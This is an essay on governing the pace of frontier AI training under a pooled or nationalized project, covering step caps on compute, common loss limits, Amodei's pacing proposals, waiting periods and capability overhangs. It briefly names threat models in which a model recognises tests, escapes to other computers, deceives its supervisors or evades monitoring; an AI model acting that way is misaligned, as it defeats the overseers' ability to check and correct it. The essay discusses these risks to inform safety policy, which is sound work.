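Various people proposed public control of AI companies in 2026, but few of the proposals addressed how large a training run should be. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. He regards advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and says the public's sovereignty is at stake. He also fears for people's jobs, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

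In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, but market incentives then co-opted the companies too. They argue that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. OpenAI executive Sam Altman has also said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

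The public could own a share of AI companies without pooling their work into one project. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public take half of each company, which would leave the companies' chips and models separate. A common owner could in principle tell them all to pause at once. This would give defenders of centralization much of what they want, and several teams could still check each other's work.

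But an owner also profits when the companies grow. President Trump was considering a government stake in AI companies in July 2026. Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York, objected that a stake would turn the government from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive and lead to cronyism (Fortune, 2026). A government in that position would lose money by delaying a large run. Adam Thierer objects to central control more generally in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that people call for it in every major technological revolution, each time arguing that powerful technology is too dangerous to leave alone.

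### The reactors of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had to decide how fast to scale up. To make plutonium for a bomb, it needed reactors far larger than any that existed. A reactor works by a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. The project built up to full size in three main steps.

| Reactor | First chain reaction | Power | Multiple of the previous reactor's power |
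|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 2 December 1942 | 0.5 watts, later 200 watts | – |
| X-10, at Oak Ridge | 4 November 1943 | 1 megawatt by design, later about 4 | 5,000 |
| B Reactor, at Hanford | 26 September 1944 | 250 megawatts by design | 250 |

The multiples use Chicago Pile-1's later power and the design power of the other two. Chicago Pile-1 showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. X-10 was a pilot plant, where staff learned to run a reactor and to separate plutonium from its fuel. So a central project under great time pressure did build an intermediate machine, but it started work on B Reactor before X-10 first ran. X-10 also used air for cooling, while B Reactor used water, so the pilot could not test the water cooling, one of the most important parts of the larger design.

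X-10 still provided a crucial warning. In the spring of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos found that its plutonium released many more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied before. The gun-type bomb they had planned for plutonium, which fires one piece of metal into another, would have started its chain reaction too early and fizzled. They abandoned the design in July and turned to implosion, which compresses the plutonium much faster. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos only in February 1945, so without X-10 the physicists might not have discovered the problem until about ten months later.

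Operating X-10 had not revealed the xenon problem. Within a day of starting, B Reactor had reached about 9 megawatts, and then its power fell until the chain reaction stopped. Some hours later the reaction restarted, then faded again. The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out that xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely well, was removing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in under seven hours. Once the reactor had stopped, the xenon decayed with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction could start again.

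The amount of xenon in a reactor depends on the reactor's power. At low power little accumulates, and nobody had noticed the effect in X-10. Wheeler had earlier considered that a fission product might poison a reactor, but no one had predicted how strongly xenon would.

The physicists' design for B Reactor called for 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel, which would not have been enough to reach full power. Engineers at DuPont, the company that built the plant, had insisted on room for 2,004, about a third more, as a margin against surprises. Operators loaded extra fuel to make up for the lost neutrons, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945.

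This is partly encouraging for a pooled project. One organisation built a pilot, learned from it, left a margin for the unknown and solved a serious problem within months. But the pilot revealed just one of the two big surprises, and the other appeared only after a scale-up of more than a hundredfold. B Reactor's operators could also raise its power gradually, much as a project can test checkpoints on the way to a full run.

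The comparison fails on the point that matters most for safety, which is how easily a problem is noticed. Xenon cut B Reactor's power, so the problem was obvious at once, whereas an unexpected ability makes a model stronger and its developers may not notice. A model might also recognise a test or escape to another company's computers, which a reactor can't do. Adding fuel overcame the xenon, but adding chips would not correct a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors. The equivalent of DuPont's extra tubes would be safeguards built for a model considerably more capable than forecast.

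### When a pooled project would choose small steps

A pooled project would be most likely to take small steps if its leaders knew that their lead was longer than the pauses they needed. Forethought notes that racing depends on the perceived lead, which may differ from the real one. Officials who know little about a rival tend to assume the worst. Good intelligence about foreign training runs could therefore make an American project more careful if it showed that rivals were further behind than officials had assumed.

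The project's leaders would also need permission to finish late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project keep the option to turn away from rapid development if evidence suggests it can't be done safely, and that it continuously assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. If a project had promised a president a result by a certain date and reserved all its chips for one run, it would have largely given up that option before seeing any evidence.

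Bad news would have to reach someone who could stop the run without being ruined by doing so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes firm reporting requirements for this reason. In *AI 2027*, the safety team's concerns become a crisis for the government only after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press, and the vote follows under immense public pressure. A secret project where nobody dared to leak might never have held the vote.

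The intermediate models would also need to be useful in themselves. The Manhattan Project had a practical reason to run X-10, because Los Alamos needed plutonium for experiments before Hanford could supply it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design that would give an AI project a similar reason to build intermediate models. The central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would be waiting for each intermediate model, and would complain if the project skipped one.

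## What rules could keep a pooled project's steps small?

A pooled project could cap how much more compute each training run may use than the last model it has finished and tested. Suppose its leaders want to train a model with ten times the compute of their best one, and the cap lets each run use at most twice as much as the one before. They can find the schedule that uses the least compute by working backwards from the final run, halving each time, which gives intermediate runs at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 times the old model's compute. Together these three runs use 8.75 times the old model's compute, which adds 87.5% to the compute needed for the final run. If each run may use up to four times as much as the last, one intermediate run at 2.5 times the old level is enough, and it adds only 25%.

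More generally, if the cap is r, the intermediate runs together cost

1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + …

times as much as the final run. However many runs there are, this sum stays below 1/(r − 1). A twofold cap therefore never quite doubles the bill, and a fourfold cap never adds more than a third.

| Cap on each step | Runs on the way to 10 times | Extra compute | Runs on the way to 100 times | Extra compute | Largest step in ECI points |
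|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 87.5% | 6 | 98% | 3 |
| 3 times | 2 | 44% | 4 | 49% | 4–5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 25% | 3 | 33% | 5–6 |
| 10 times | 0 | 0% | 1 | 10% | 9–10 |

A project with a very large stock of chips would spend more time on testing than on the extra runs. By the earlier upper estimate, the five leading developers' chips could complete a run with ten times Grok 4's compute in about 12 days, if someone could link them all. The three intermediate runs under a twofold cap would take another 10 or 11 days, but three weeks of testing after each would add 63 days. If the final run took 100 days instead, the whole sequence would last about 250 days, or just over eight months. The field normally takes about that long to make the same gain, so the project would be ahead of the trend only by whatever it had learned about better methods on the way.

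Smaller steps help most near a danger level. In the earlier example, a developer's best model was 7 points short of such a level, and a tenfold run took the developer past it. Under a twofold cap, the intermediate models would be about 1, 4 and 7 points better than the old one, so testers would see one model 3 points short of the level and another at about the level. Under a fourfold cap, they would see only the model 3 points short. A rule could also accept finished copies of checkpoints as intermediate models, which would be cheaper than separate runs.

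### Compute triggers in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI once wrote similar multiples into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase.

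If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a fourfold trigger requires tests about every five months and a twofold trigger about every two and a half. A tenfold run with unchanged methods would set off Anthropic's fourfold trigger once and OpenAI's twofold trigger three times. But these triggers only required tests, so a developer could plan a run of any size and keep going as long as the results raised no concerns.

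OpenAI's revision of April 2025 dropped the multiple. The revised version applies to any deployment that could plausibly bring a model to a danger level for which the company has no approved safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on regular risk reports, such as the one from August. Both companies now depend largely on judgement instead of a calculation. That makes sense when models improve in ways that compute doesn't capture, but it leaves outsiders with no number to check.

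### Gains that a compute cap misses

A cap on compute limits only one source of progress, because training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become about 2.4 times as efficient in the six months between two runs, and a second run with twice the compute would have almost five times the effective compute. If methods accounted for the whole thirtyfold yearly growth, the second run would have 11 times the effective compute, so a twofold cap would allow the tenfold step it is meant to prevent.

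The problem would be worst when the companies first merged. If their combined methods were twice as efficient as any one company's, the first run under a twofold cap would be a fourfold step.

A cap on effective compute would close this gap if the project could measure how much its new methods add. It could train small models with the old and new recipes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. But a method that helps small models may help large ones by a different amount, and loss doesn't show gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, equivalent to roughly 40 times the compute under the earlier conversion. OpenAI could calculate that multiple only after building and testing o1, but a cap on training has to be applied beforehand.

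Fixed limits on compute have the same weakness and also go out of date. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a law banning runs above that size would not have stopped them.

### Common limits on loss

Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses more compute or finds better pretraining methods, so a limit on loss covers both. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who for this reason considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

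Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to start a system of common limits on training, although the figures help competitors judge the company's progress. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would commit not to cross a first limit, defined by loss and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable as loss falls. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

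He wants developers to agree on how to test models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects new transformative abilities, before anyone uses one. A tenfold increase in compute could cross that whole range in one step. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute would lower that to about 0.65 if the irreducible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.5, or 0.69 if it is 0.6. Doubling the compute would lower it only to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.72, so a project that moved by doublings would have a finished model to study before it entered the range. Nobody knows the true irreducible loss, and the estimate ignores better methods, which would make each step larger.

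At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in about ten weeks, so such a rule would begin to matter soon after the companies adopted it.

### Comparing losses between companies

Companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would make its models look closer to any common loss limit than they are.

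In principle, the correction is simply to divide each model's total loss on a passage by the number of characters in the passage. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and its model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 1,170. Another splits the same passage into 1,800 tokens and its model's loss is 0.65 per token, which also totals 1,170. The two models predict the passage equally well, although the second has a much lower loss per token. People at OpenAI quickly replied to the criticism that the adjustment isn't hard and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Davidmanheim thinks that someone who proposes a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs correcting.

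A common test text would still be necessary. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. A pooled project would mostly avoid this difficulty, because it could use one tokenizer and one private test set for all its models.

### What a loss limit would leave out

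凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea but raised three objections. One is that loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

He also thinks developers could evade a limit while giving up almost nothing, because some changes to training make the loss worse without making the finished model any less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. It could still be very capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. Anyone would spot this trick, but subtler ones may exist.

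Auditors could read the training code and data for signs that a company had deliberately worsened its model's loss on the common test. They could also briefly train a copy of the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happen to worsen its loss on the test. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage the score, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

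Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models whose behaviour departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's account of Kaplan's post, companies could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

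The objection about reinforcement learning seems the most serious for a pooled project. Under a loss limit, the project would have more chips than it could use in pretraining, and a large reinforcement learning run would be the obvious use for the rest. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI researcher as good as the best humans in the field. That model could then probably help build stronger ones without breaking the limit.

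Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He says his main aim is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. These measurements would catch a jump like o1's. But developers can make them only on a finished model, so they are more useful for deciding whether to take the next step than for predicting how large it will be.

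Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down. They would address the gap in its coverage by adding rules rather than rejecting the limit, and they expect developers and auditors to improve the standard once it exists. Pachocki has not said who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to do it.

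### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He proposed that companies host outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the essays, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax.

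*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself.

Several of these would apply before a model reaches the public. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block releases and internal training if the danger to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure that would prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. As Parekh summarizes it, the pacing principle would stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels unless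 its safety and security had improved to match.

The pacing principle is the part that could directly prevent a large jump, if officials applied it to the capability they expected from a planned run. They would then depend on forecasts, which have weaknesses across a tenfold gap. Lifland supports the power to block training but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research.

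### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit would impose a waiting period rather than cap the size of a run. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, with no person involved.

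A pooled project could obey this rule and still take a tenfold step. It would then have two or three months to study the new model before the model sped up the project's research. The delay protects against a chain of jumps but not the first one. The rule would have little effect on a jump that came from a larger run alone.

Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might become automated. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied from January 2027 to every improvement in the companies' models, it would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

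Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. In Lifland's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if companies continued the practice for the whole period of automation.

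### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and it may delay the run further. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

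In this case, a company gave up part of its lead without a merger or a government order. Parekh lists other sacrifices Anthropic made. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were moving. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. But these steps are voluntary, and Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

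A rule that pauses releases could make the steps the public sees larger. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. The pause protects people from misuse, but if Anthropic trains more than one model in the meantime, the public will go straight from the last released model to whichever one Anthropic releases next.

The six-week pause may also delay dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. In Lifland's model, the delay is only two or three days, though he thinks this is somewhat too low. Anthropic's research continues while the run waits. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes methods about 23% more efficient, so the run starts later but uses better methods. The pause still provides a full six weeks to prepare on security and alignment.

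Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The rules he proposes would fit within such a lead, and so would the 63 days of tests under a twofold cap. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring about that agreement.

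### The White House accord

Six companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

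- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and they should keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
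- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how large a training run may be, how far a model may exceed the last one, or how quickly a company may move to the next. A company could follow the accord exactly and still make a tenfold jump, provided it monitored the model during training.

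The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, stay optimistic and self-police.

Its most useful part for pacing may be the promise to meet. OpenAI's Sam Altman cited the promise to develop common standards when he endorsed Pachocki's article, so the companies already have a forum to negotiate limits on loss. The promise on outside auditors is close to what Amodei had proposed. An auditor who sees a model during training could also verify that the run stays within a size limit, if the companies agreed on one.

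### What builds up behind a limit

Any rule that holds capability back can create an overhang. Chips and better methods keep accumulating, but no frontier model uses them fully. If the rule ends suddenly, a developer can use the whole backlog in its next run.

The earlier growth rates give a rough idea of the size. The table assumes that a limit freezes the capability of frontier models for one year and then disappears.

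| What keeps growing during the year | Growth in effective compute | Jump when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | 5 times | 7 ECI points |
| Methods | 6 times | 7 ECI points |
| Both | 30 times | 14 ECI points |

A year's full backlog is therefore larger than the jump people fear from a tenfold pooled run. These figures are probably too high for a strict limit, because researchers would have weaker models to help them and it is hard to perfect a method without trying it at full scale. Still, OpenAI's stored-up research from 2024 and 2025 suggests that the effect can be large.

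The AI Futures Project modelled how capability might change under several kinds of limit. Larsen and colleagues find that nearly every way of slowing down causes something to build up. A cap on capability or loss builds up unused methods. Their own favoured plan, in which companies shift chips from research to serving customers, builds up compute that a company could shift back to research. A waiting period leaves a gap between the best finished models and the weaker ones that researchers may use. Pachocki's limit on loss would build up somewhat less than a cap on all capabilities because post-training could continue.

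They worry most about unused methods. A spy can steal a method much more easily than a data centre, and a company that abandoned the limit could quickly get close to where it would have been without one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same objection to any rule that restricts only the models companies train. He expects the slowdown would end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

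Larsen and colleagues reply that the time gained can be worth more than the time lost later. Suppose the field would normally gain 14 points a year and a dangerous ability lies 7 points ahead. Without a limit, the ability arrives after six months. With a one-year limit followed by three months of rapid catch-up, it arrives after about 13 months. People have seven more months to prepare, but once the limit ends, capability rises those 7 points in about five weeks.

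Whether this is a good exchange depends on what people can do with the seven months. They can secure data centres, repair software and write laws without a stronger model. If they need to learn how a slightly stronger model misbehaves, waiting won't help much, and five weeks may be too short to learn it while capabilities are rising. Google DeepMind's plan relies on learning from slightly stronger models, so anyone following it would have more reason than most to worry about a limit ending suddenly.

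Larsen and colleagues point out that developers could also lift a limit gradually, or never lift it completely. They could cap the size of each step, for example, but the time between steps matters as much. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it doubles about every two and a half months. If a rule allowed one doubling a month, a developer would clear a year's backlog in about eight months, counting the new progress that arrived in the meantime. If it allowed one every two months, clearing the backlog would take about four and a half years, and capability would rise only slightly faster than on the old trend.

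They would prefer to prevent the backlog too, by limiting research into better pretraining methods. Such limits would be hard to police, since a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. A cap on research compute is easier to check and slows the same work indirectly.

A step cap would work the same way on the compute overhang that pooling itself creates. A project that adopted a cap from the start would put the combined chips to use gradually.

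### Enforcing the rules on one project or on several companies

A step cap is easier to define for one project, because there is only one latest tested model to measure from. With five companies, lawmakers must decide whether to measure each company's step from its own best model or from the industry's best. If they use the company's own model, a company that has fallen behind must train several models that add nothing to what the world already knows. If they use the industry's best, a weaker company could make a large jump in one run and reach a level of capability it has no experience with, though others do.

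A single project can also follow a limit on loss or a waiting period with less fear of losing out than competing companies can. A company that secretly used a new model for research during the 90 days could gain on its rivals. The rivals would struggle to detect this, so each company would want evaluators inside all the others. A single project has no domestic rival to suspect, and its leaders can order staff to wait.

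The same is true when a limit ends. Five companies with a year of unused methods would each be tempted to be the first to use them. A single project could plan the steps in advance, although a foreign rival might still make it hurry.

Outside checks are easier to impose on several companies than on a single government project. A government that regulates private developers is separate from them and has little reason to hide their failures. If it runs the only project, it has to police itself, and the administration that promised the result also decides whether to block a dangerous run. There may be no equivalent of the accord's board committee, since a state project needn't have a board. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated the US nuclear power industry until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

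A state project could replace some of the scrutiny that rival companies provide by opening every training run to evaluators who answer to the legislature or to allied governments. These evaluators would need the right to see the project's compute records and to test each finished model themselves. Otherwise, the project could ask a model easy questions for a few days and declare it tested.

Lawmakers would have the most influence before the merger, while other developers still have the chips to compete. They could write the step cap into the law that creates the project and release the money for each run only after the evaluators had reported on the previous model. To skip a step, the project would then have to ask for the money in advance and explain why.
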